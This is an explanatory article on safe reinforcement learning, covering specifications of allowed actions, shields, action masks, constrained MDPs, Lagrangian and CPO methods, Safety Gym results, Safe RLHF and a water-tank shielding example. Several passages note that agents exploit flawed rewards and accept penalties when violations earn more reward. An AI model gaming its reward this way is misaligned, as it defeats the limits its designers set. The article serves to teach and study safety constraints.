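# Declarative specifications of allowed actions and safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents

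## How a specification of allowed actions differs from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards choices that bring more reward. Engineers use it for games, robots, data centre cooling and fine-tuning language models.

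A reward works well for expressing what the agent should achieve but poorly for stating what it must never do, so some designers put the limits in a separate machine-readable specification. The specification lists the actions the agent may take, the limits it must respect, and which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. A component outside the agent can then check each action against it.

### The learning loop

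*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) uses a delivery drone to explain the loop. The drone flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. At each step it can move north, east, south or west. In one cell next to a building, flying north takes the drone to the free cell ahead with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind pushes it into the wall. The drone receives a reward for reaching its destination and a small penalty for each step.

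The cells are the *states* of this problem. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action) make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of an agent's task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there. The agent usually doesn't know the probabilities at first and has to learn by trying actions. It maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of its rewards $r_t$ over time, where the discount factor $\gamma$, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

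In the reinforcement learning literature, a "policy" is the mapping from states to actions that training produces. Security engineers and building managers use the same word for a set of rules about what people or programs may do. The two have little in common, since a drone can have a policy in the first sense even if nobody wrote a rule for it. Calling the mapping the *learned policy* and the rules the *specification* avoids confusing them.

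### A price or a prohibition

Subtracting points for a collision discourages the drone from hitting buildings but does not rule it out. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Bista, 2026), lists ways a penalty of −100 can fail. The agent may still choose the collision if it expects enough reward elsewhere, if the penalty is out of scale with the other rewards, or if its estimates are off in unfamiliar states. An agent that maximises reward will accept a penalty whenever the violation gains it more reward than the penalty removes. Under a constraint, a learned policy that breaks the limit does not count as a solution, however much reward it collects.

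Choosing the size of a penalty is also difficult. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, point out that a low collision penalty can lead a robot to take too many risks, while a high one can discourage exploration. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the general reason. The weight on a penalty sets how much violating the limit counts against performance on the task, but the designer learns only after training how many violations result. In their example, a search for the weight that would make a neural network 50% sparse took seven full training runs.

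The point about accountability seems more important. If someone raises the permitted number of collisions per thousand flights from zero to one, a reviewer can see that the rule has changed. Lowering the collision penalty in a reward from 100 to 80 may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning.

*ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should write a better reward instead of adding a separate cost signal, which is one more thing to specify. Its agents learned their tasks while avoiding unsafe states, in tests where earlier methods often violated their constraints. This is a fair criticism of methods that cap the total cost of violations, but the advice helps less when the reward has a flaw that nobody has noticed. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes test environments in which the highest-scoring behaviour is unsafe, because real rewards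 can have such flaws and agents exploit them. A better reward also doesn't let a regulator or a building owner read the limits and change them without retraining the agent. Soft preferences, such as a smooth ride, can still go in the reward, and Ramirez and colleagues themselves leave soft preferences to penalties.

### What goes into a specification

For the drone, a short specification might look like this:

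```
facts      building, people_below, restricted, battery
permit     north, east, south, west, hover, land
forbid     entering a building cell
forbid     land, when people_below
forbid     entering a restricted cell
limit      battery at least 20 percent while airborne
priority   building > people_below > restricted > battery
fallback   hover
```

The rules are written in terms of *facts*. The drone's state may consist of coordinates, wind readings and camera images, and a labelling function translates each state into the named facts that hold in it. The people who write the rules can choose these facts without knowing how the agent represents the world. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) builds its framework on this separation, in which an authority and the agent use different sets of features to describe the same world. The translation can be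 wrong, though. Könighofer and colleagues note that enforcement can keep an agent out of states marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly. If the vision system misses a crowd, the drone can land on it without breaking any rule.

The *permit* line lists the actions the drone may take, and the *forbid* lines rule some of them out in particular circumstances. Suppose the drone could also save battery by releasing its parcel in mid-air. Default deny forbids whatever is not expressly permitted, so the drone may not do this, because "release" is not on the list. Under the opposite convention, which permits whatever is not expressly forbidden, the designer would have had to anticipate this action and forbid it.

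A *limit* sets a numerical bound on a quantity. Rules can also concern the order of events. For example, a rule might require a drone that has begun to land to continue landing at the next step. Designers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "next" and "eventually".

*Priorities* determine which rule the drone follows when two conflict. Suppose the battery drops to 19 percent over a crowded square. The battery limit requires the drone to land, but the rule about people forbids it. Under the priority line, the drone must fly past the square before landing and go around any restricted cell on the way.

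The *fallback* is what happens when the agent's choice is refused. Könighofer and colleagues mention braking and landing as typical fallbacks. A fallback has to be safe in the state where it takes over; hovering, for example, is unsafe for a drone with one percent of its battery left. The enforcement component therefore has to step in while a safe fallback still exists, which may be before the agent chooses an action that would itself break a rule. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) includes this in its definition of a verified safe action, which requires that every state the action can lead to is safe and leaves at least one further safe action.

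### Declarative and procedural rules

Apart from the fallback, the drone's specification is *declarative*, meaning that it states what must be true and gives no flying instructions. A *procedural* rule states how to do something, for example "at 25 percent battery, climb to 40 metres, turn towards the nearest landing pad, fly there and descend". An engineer can test such a procedure step by step. But it fixes the route in advance, which leaves the agent nothing to learn, and it can fail in situations its author did not foresee.

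*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats a specification as a set of allowed traces, where a trace is a sequence of observations and actions. A system satisfies the specification if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. With several rules, the allowed traces are those that satisfy all of them, so a new rule can shrink the set but never permit a trace that an old rule excluded. This no longer holds when rules have priorities. Over the crowded square, no action satisfies every rule, and the priority line determines which rule the agent may break.

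Declarative rules can also define the reward. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, cover declarative rewards alongside declarative safety constraints, and Krasowski and colleagues describe several methods that turn a temporal-logic formula into a reward. The result is easier to read than a hand-tuned penalty, but the agent can still break the rule if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere.

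### Every step, on average, or with a given probability

"The drone must not enter restricted cells" can mean at least three different things. To state them exactly, researchers give each state and action a cost $c(s,a)$, a second signal that counts harm, and set a cost limit $\xi$. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common formulations. Most of the practical difference lies between these:

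| The limit holds | Formal statement | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | $c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi$ for every $t$, with probability 1 | No step goes over the limit |
| On average | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \xi$ | Bad flights, if enough good ones offset them |
| With a given probability | $\Pr(s_t \text{ is safe for all } t) \ge 1-\delta$ | A share $\delta$ of flights may break the rule, by any amount |

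A hard constraint limits the damage in every episode, which is much stricter than limiting the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference with a small problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends both. If total damage may never exceed five, the best learned policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is five in every episode. If damage may not exceed five *on average*, an optimal learned policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Damage then averages exactly five, but one episode in six has none and about 13 in a hundred have more than ten units, over twice the limit. The average reward is the same in both cases, so the looser limit doesn't improve it.

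The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, as Wachi and colleagues note. A designer who caps the expected number at 0.01 per flight therefore knows that at most one flight in a hundred enters an unsafe state. However, capping the probability at 1 percent does not cap the expected number at 0.01. If one flight in a hundred strays into a restricted cell and stays for fifty steps, the probability is 1 percent but the expected number of visits is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, likewise treats the two as different requirements, since a suitable cost limit can imply the probability limit without being equivalent to it.

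A hard constraint is reliable only if the model it is based on is accurate. Krasowski and colleagues write that, in practice, designers often settle for "legal" safety, under which an unavoidable accident caused by someone else does not count as a violation.

### Where enforcement happens

There are three places to apply a specification: in the training objective, before the agent chooses, and after it has chosen.

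The designer can put the limits in the training objective, as penalties or as costs with a cost limit, and the agent learns to respect them. This is convenient because it requires no model of the environment, since the agent learns from experience what is dangerous. But at deployment the limits exist only as a tendency of the learned policy, so nothing blocks a bad action before it reaches the motors.

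An action mask enforces the specification before the agent chooses, by listing the actions allowed in the current state. Next to the building, where the wind may carry a northbound drone into the wall, the mask leaves out north and the agent picks from the remaining actions. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, and several common algorithms have versions that do.

Enforcement after the agent chooses an action works with almost any agent. The component either lets the action through or replaces it with the fallback, a random safe action, or the safe action closest to the agent's choice. The last option requires a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for turn angles but not for discrete actions such as "hover" and "land". If the agent chose north and the component made it hover, the reward that follows results from hovering, and crediting it to north would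 teach the agent something false. Könighofer and colleagues and Bista both recommend learning from the action that was actually carried out.

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection (choosing the closest safe action) on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe. Replacement, the crudest method, performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Training also improved when the agent lost some reward each time the safety check intervened. So a penalty is still useful alongside a hard constraint to steer the agent away from the boundary, as long as safety does not depend on the penalty.

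These approaches come from different traditions. The constrained MDP, which adds costs and cost limits to an MDP, goes back to Eitan Altman's work in the 1990s. Run-time monitors come from control engineering, where the Simplex architecture lets a simple trusted controller take over from a complicated one. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) count Simplex among the ideas behind shields, which are enforcement components computed from a formal specification and a model of the environment. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for systems that did not learn, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to learning agents two years later.

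### Safety while the agent is still learning

An agent that learns by trial and error makes many of its mistakes early, when it knows least. *Safe exploration* means obeying the safety rules while learning. Alshiekh and colleagues define it strictly, counting exploration as safe only if the agent never visits an undesirable state.

Limits in the training objective do not normally prevent unsafe actions during training. The agent can still try any action, and it learns to avoid collisions by colliding, or at least by coming close often enough to generalise. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to hit it. Without a shield, the agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent, but it collided many times during training. The shielded agent had no collisions and learned in a fraction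 of the time.

Those collisions do no damage in a simulator, but on a real machine the first one may end the experiment. A guarantee about the final learned policy doesn't help a drone that is destroyed during training. Training in simulation avoids only part of the problem, because engineers may still want to fine-tune the agent on the real machine. Some agents also keep learning for as long as they are in use, so limits that hold only after training would never take effect.

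To explore safely, an agent needs outside knowledge of dangers it has not yet encountered. Someone must therefore write the specification, and usually a model of how the environment can respond, before the first trial. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that methods with hard guarantees do not apply where nobody can build a trustworthy model.

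## Cost budgets: constrained reinforcement learning on Safety Gym

Constrained reinforcement learning can be used even when nobody can build a trustworthy model of the environment. The designer specifies only a cost function, which measures harm, and a limit on how much is acceptable. The agent then learns from experience how to stay within that limit.

### The constrained MDP

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* set out the theory. There can be several cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each with its own limit, usually written $d_1, \dots, d_m$. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a learned policy $\pi$, and let $J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$ be its expected discounted cost of type $i$. The task is then

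$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Each kind of harm has its own limit, so a designer can cap a drone's collisions and its noise separately, without deciding how much noise is as bad as one collision.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) notes that linear programming finds the optimum if the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known. A robot with a camera and a dozen joints meets neither condition, so researchers turned to methods that learn from samples.

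### A penalty compared with a limit

Suppose the delivery drone can take two routes to its destination. The fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, measured in minutes spent over houses. The slow route earns a reward of 6 at a cost of 1. The specification limits the average cost to 2.

A designer who uses a fixed penalty subtracts $w$ points for each unit of cost, so the fast route scores $10 - 4w$ and the slow one $6 - w$. If $w$ is below $4/3$, the drone always flies fast, at twice the permitted cost. If $w$ is above $4/3$, it always flies slowly and uses only half of its allowance. At $w = 4/3$ both routes score the same, so the penalty still doesn't favour a cost of 2.

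Under the constraint, the drone can take the fast route with probability $p$. Its average cost is $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$, which reaches the limit of 2 at $p = 1/3$. Its average reward is then $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 \approx 7.33$, 22 percent more than the slow route's reward of 6.

The tipping point of 4/3 also does not depend on the limit. If the owner raises the limit to 3, the drone should fly fast two thirds of the time, but the tipping point remains 4/3. A reader therefore cannot infer the designer's limit from the penalty alone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the same objection to penalties as Ramirez and colleagues in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and add that even a penalty that eventually leads to safe behaviour does not keep the agent safe while it learns.

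At the constrained optimum, the drone incurs a cost of 4, double the limit, on one delivery in three, but it still satisfies the specification because only the expected cost is limited. If the people in the houses care about each flight, the owner has to cap the cost of each flight. The drone must then always fly slowly, and the reward drops from 7.33 to 6. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object to expected costs because a car that keeps its distance on average can still collide in a single time step.

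### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training until the cost meets the limit. With one constraint, the designer writes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda$, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, and the other terms combine into $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\right]$. Maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, and any standard algorithm can do it.

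The remaining problem is to choose $\lambda$. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ that any learned policy reaches at that price. If a learned policy respects the limit, $J_C(\pi) - d$ is zero or negative, so its $\mathcal{L}$ is at least as large as its reward. It follows that $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best reward available within the limit, whatever the price. The most informative of these upper bounds is the lowest one, so the method looks for the $\lambda$ that minimises $D$. For the drone,

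$$D(\lambda) = \max(10 - 4\lambda,\; 6 - \lambda) + 2\lambda = \max(10 - 2\lambda,\; 6 + \lambda),$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = 4/3$, where it equals 7.33, the constrained optimum.

An agent that is still learning doesn't know the function $D$, but it can estimate the slope. Where the best response $\pi_\lambda$ is unique, the slope of $D$ at $\lambda$ is $d - J_C(\pi_\lambda)$, the unused part of the allowance. A downhill step of size $\eta$ gives the update

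$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_\lambda) - d)\bigr).$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. Taking the maximum with zero keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative, which would reward unsafe behavior. In practice, the algorithm alternates small updates of the agent with small updates of $\lambda$ instead of waiting for the agent to finish learning at each value of $\lambda$.

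With $\eta = 0.1$, the drone starts at $\lambda = 0$. The fast route is 2 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.2 per round and reaches 1.4 after seven rounds. The drone then switches to the slow route, which is 1 under the limit, and $\lambda$ drops to 1.3. From then on, it repeats a cycle of one fast round ($\lambda$ rises to 1.5) and two slow rounds ($\lambda$ falls to 1.4, then 1.3), so its average cost is 2 and its average reward is 7.33.

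But the drone was over the limit in each of the first seven rounds, so the method doesn't guarantee that the limit is met during training. Also, only the average over many rounds meets the limit, so an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment ends up with a drone that always flies fast. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses this by including the multiplier in the state the agent observes, so the deployed agent can keep switching behaviour as the multiplier changes.

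If the owner set the limit at 0.5, neither route would satisfy it and the penalty weight would rise forever, so the engineer would at least notice a problem. When several limits cannot all be met, however, a constrained MDP does not specify which one takes priority.

### When the right price exists

For the drone, the lowest upper bound equals the best reward within the limit. In other optimisation problems the two can differ by an amount called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a general class of learned policies, even though the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, which would make a gap seem likely.

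By randomising between routes, the drone can reach every combination of cost and reward on the straight line between slow and fast. If it always had to take the same route, the best reward within the limit would be 6, but the bound would still be 7.33, leaving a gap of 1.33.

A zero gap means the search for the right penalties is a convex problem with one unknown per constraint, however large the neural network is. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* concludes that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding these penalties. That seems too optimistic, since *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* warns that the theorem does not make every such problem solvable. For neural networks, the result holds only approximately, and only if the network is flexible enough.

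The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. A designer may know only that the wind pushes the drone off course with a probability between 5 and 15 percent, and may want the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a range of transition probabilities and a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range narrows to a single value. So a designer who wants the limit to hold across a range can lose the guarantee that some penalty weight will achieve it.

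### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues wanted the agent to stay close to its limit at every update, rather than only at the end. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), collects experience with the current learned policy $\pi_k$ and then solves a small optimisation problem to find the next one:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_\pi \quad & \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \\
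\text{subject to} \quad & J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d, \\
& \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .
\end{aligned}$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ measures how much more reward an action brings than $\pi_k$ would earn on average from the same state, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ does the same for cost. The first constraint uses experience from the old learned policy to predict the cost of the new one. This prediction is reliable only if the two behave similarly, so the second constraint limits how far they may differ. ($\bar{D}_{KL}$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between their action probabilities.)

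Because the prediction can be wrong, the new learned policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the excess:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new learned policy in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would allow an excess of 140. This is a worst case, and actual overshoots can be much smaller, but nobody could offer it to a regulator as a safety guarantee. A stricter version of the update satisfies the limit exactly in theory. The paper sets it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical.

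### Safety Gym in 2019

OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, released on 21 November 2019, gave researchers a common set of 18 benchmark tasks. In each task, a simulated robot (a point, a car or a four-legged walker) reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one path. The agent earns rewards from the task and incurs costs for unsafe contact. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. At one unit per unsafe step and 1,000 steps per episode, that allows one unsafe step in forty.

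Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the final agent's reward and cost, as well as the average cost over all of training, which includes accidents that happen while the agent is learning.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared CPO with two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, each with and without a Lagrangian multiplier. CPO did poorly against the Lagrangian versions, which surprised the three researchers, one of whom, Joshua Achiam, was the first author of CPO. The paper describes CPO as calculating its penalty from scratch at each update, which may partly explain the result. A multiplier keeps rising while the cost is too high, whereas CPO relies each time on a new prediction that may be inaccurate.

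### Survival instead of a budget

Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, adds tasks in which simulated animals and humanoids must run without exceeding a speed limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of constraint on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks.

Their method gives each step a continuation probability $\alpha = e^{-kc}$ instead of adding up violations, where $c$ is the size of the violation and $k$ sets how strictly the method treats it. The algorithm multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by $\alpha$, as if the agent might "die" after a violation and collect nothing more, although the simulation continues. With $k = 0.9$, the final setting in these tests, a violation of size 1 cuts the value of all later rewards to about 41 percent. The constraint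 sets a minimum probability of surviving to a randomly chosen time. In many cases the altered reward deters violations enough that the designer doesn't need to adjust a multiplier.

The table gives average reward and average cost after one million training steps. AS-SAC and VT-MPO are two versions of the survival method. MPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with a more elaborate rule for updating the multiplier, and MPO has no constraint. The cost limit is 25 throughout.

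| Task (reward / cost) | AS-SAC | VT-MPO | CPO | MPO-PID | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2779 / 0.4 | 829 / 1.3 | 1522 / 20.0 | 543 / 33.7 | 1136 / 254 |
| HalfCheetah | 2608 / 0.2 | 2021 / 1.6 | 1163 / 18.2 | 2498 / 47.9 | 8654 / 979 |
| Humanoid | 5549 / 0.0 | 2683 / 0.3 | 881 / 7.2 | 2500 / 1.1 | 2395 / 1.2 |
| Hopper | 681 / 3.5 | 1293 / 0.2 | 1115 / 18.8 | 1269 / 76.7 | 1643 / 410 |
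| RacecarCircle | 26.6 / 22.6 | 1.0 / 7.3 | 1.6 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 9.8 | 1.1 / 10.8 |
| PointPush | −0.3 / 80.7 | 1.8 / 13.4 | 0.4 / 18.3 | 2.4 / 30.0 | 6.3 / 36.3 |
| PointGoal | 25.6 / 57.6 | 15.6 / 59.6 | 8.2 / 32.8 | 12.9 / 29.5 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| CarButton | 0.1 / 311 | 15.5 / 303 | −0.8 / 41.0 | 0.5 / 61.8 | 26.0 / 250 |

The 2019 ranking does not hold here. CPO met the cost limit on six of the eight tasks and the Lagrangian method on two. C-TRPO, a 2025 method related to CPO, met it on five and exceeded it by 0.7 on a sixth. The underlying algorithms differ, so this isn't a clean test of one kind of constraint against another, but it suggests that the earlier ranking partly reflected particular implementations.

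AS-SAC earned far more reward than CPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with an average cost near zero. This suits a designer who wants as few violations as possible, but not one who intended a cost budget of 25, because the same setting led to a cost of 0.4 on Ant and 311 on CarButton. Milosevic and colleagues explain that the budget doesn't reliably limit average cost because survival probability doesn't capture how severe violations are. If nine episodes in ten are clean and the tenth is a disaster, the survival probability is about 0.9 however bad the disaster is, while the average cost grows with its size. They prove that survival probability can stay fixed while the expected cost becomes arbitrarily large, and find that the two measures roughly correspond on Ant and HalfCheetah but not on CarButton.

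More training helps on some tasks. After three million steps, AS-SAC met the limit on PointGoal with a reward of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3. CarButton remained unsolved, as AS-SAC's cost fell to 4.0 but its reward fell to −1.6. In the best published result after ten million steps, the car meets the limit with a cost of 11.9 by pressing hardly any buttons, so its reward is 0.1, compared with 26.0 for the unconstrained agent.

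The survival method makes unsafe actions less attractive but does not prohibit them. Its inventors recommend shields or similar mechanisms where unsafe actions must be ruled out.

### Staying within the limit while learning

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a stronger guarantee that the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds and tracks where that model is uncertain. It then samples several complete models that are consistent with what it knows. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost stays below the limit, minus a safety margin, in every sampled model. If even one model predicts a higher cost for a policy, the agent doesn't try that policy yet.

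This caution could keep the agent in situations it already knows, so the algorithm also requires each episode to visit situations uncertain enough for the agent to learn from. Exploration ends once no safe learned policy can meet this requirement.

If the algorithm draws enough models, at least one is probably close to the real environment, and a learned policy that is safe in all of them is then safe in the real environment too. The theorem guarantees with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$, that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It requires substantial prior knowledge, including a bound on the initial model's error and at least one learned policy that is safe in every environment within that bound. Because the guarantee covers only expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit.

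In tests on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole, the algorithm reached near-optimal reward and stayed within the limit throughout training. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. For a fair comparison with earlier work, the researchers used a faster way of drawing models that the proof does not cover, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these runs.

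The planner in these tests handled the limit with a fixed penalty on only the part of the expected cost above the limit. This is consistent with the drone example, where a penalty on the excess alone, with any weight above 4/3, gives the right mixture of one third fast and two thirds slow. The limit appears in the formula, so a reader can find it and change it.

For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the statistical models with five neural networks, and the theorem does not cover this version. After training offline on a fixed set of recorded data, it stayed within the cost limit in every training episode on tasks from Safety Gym and another benchmark, over 25 runs per task. They also tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. Starting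 from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving, the car improved over 75 episodes while staying within the limit. This is better evidence than another simulated result, though it comes from three runs.

Lin and colleagues report a violation probability of exactly zero on a much easier version of CarGoal, another Safety Gymnasium task. They fixed the layout and reduced the task to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. They also gave the agent an emergency mode that blocks any move into a hazard, so the agent only had to learn when to use it. Their figures come from evaluations of saved agents and exclude violations during exploration.

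### When people's judgements define the cost

In Safety Gym, a few lines of code can check whether a robot is touching a hazard, but nobody can write such a test for whether a language model's answer is harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore learns the cost from human judgements.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. A single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two can conflict, for instance when someone asks how to pick a lock. In Safe RLHF, people judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, and also whether each answer is harmful at all. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harm judgements train a cost model that scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. The language model then learns to maximise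 reward while keeping its average cost under a limit, using a multiplier that rises and falls as in the drone example. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from about 53 percent to about 2.5 percent.

The limit still applies only to the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. The tenth answer may be dangerous, but the method does not block it when a user asks for it.

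*SafeVLA* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same optimisation to robots. It trains a vision–language–action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "find the cup" into movements. In simulated homes, the agent incurs a cost for unsafe events such as collisions with fragile objects. The paper reports about 84 percent less accumulated cost than the previous best method, with slightly more tasks completed. People wrote the rules for what counts as unsafe, and the simulator applies them, so the network learns only to predict future cost. In a real kitchen, there is no simulator to record costs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that an image may show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. A robot that had to measure its own costs from images would therefore need a learned judgement of, say, whether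 a glass is about to slip.

A hand-written cost function with a limit is clearly a declarative specification, but it is narrower than the drone's specification because it has no list of permitted actions and no fallback. A new limit also takes effect only after more training.

Limits that are easy to understand can also depend on performance more than they appear to. In a second experiment, Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to walk under limits in physical units, such as 80 newton-metres of torque at the knee and a ground force of 1.3 times body weight. They found these limits through an extensive search for the most human-like gait, and the limit for the lower back was 10, 40 or 80 newton-metres depending on the model and the run. They were using the limits as tuning parameters, much as other designers use reward weights.

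A constraint on a learned cost, such as "average cost at most zero", is still declarative, but most of its content is no longer readable because what counts as costly depends on thousands of human judgements and on how a neural network generalises from them. Ray and colleagues anticipated the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They replied that separating the "don'ts" from the "dos" helps because a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, and that people can teach a cost function by the same methods as a reward. In Safe RLHF, the separation lets developers tighten the cost limit without asking anyone to judge helpfulness again. The labellers' written instructions are probably the closest thing to a specification that an outsider could read. However, the agent never trains on them directly,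 so changing them has no effect until people have labelled new examples and developers have retrained both the cost model and the agent.

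## A water tank controller and its shield

A shield prevents the harm that a cost limit permits, but it needs a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues explain shielding with the example of a hot water tank, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level. Nobody knows exactly how, so an agent learns by trial and error when to open and close the valve. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

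### The rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, makes statements about a sequence of steps, which for the tank are one second apart. Facts such as "level > 0" or "open" are true or false at each step. $X\,p$ means that $p$ is true at the next step, and $G\,p$ means that $p$ is true at every step from now on. (LTL also has $F$ for "eventually" and $U$ for "until", but the tank doesn't need them.) The specification is

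$$\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \\
\wedge\;\; & G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\wedge\;\; & G\bigl((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\bigr) \\
\wedge\;\; & G\bigl((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open}\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

The two lines about the level keep the tank from running dry or overflowing. In the line below them, "open ∧ X close" describes the moment just before the valve closes. The valve must still be closed two and three steps after that moment, so it stays closed for three seconds in total. The last line is the same rule for opening.

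This is a *safety specification*, meaning that every violation occurs after a finite number of steps and cannot be undone later. "The tank never overflows" is a safety specification, but "the tank is eventually full" is not, because a tank that has been half empty for a week may still fill up. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues covers only safety specifications. Goals such as filling the tank are harder to enforce because, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, a shield may step in just before the agent would have reached the goal on its own.

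### From formula to game

An algorithm translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a set of states and transitions that records just enough of the past to determine whether the next step breaks a rule. The tank's automaton has six states and an error state. Three states represent a valve that has been open for one second, two seconds, or at least three seconds, and the other three represent a closed valve in the same way. The valve may change its setting after keeping it for three seconds. Changing it earlier leads to the error state, as does a water level below 1 litre or above 99 litres. These limits leave a margin of one litre at each end.

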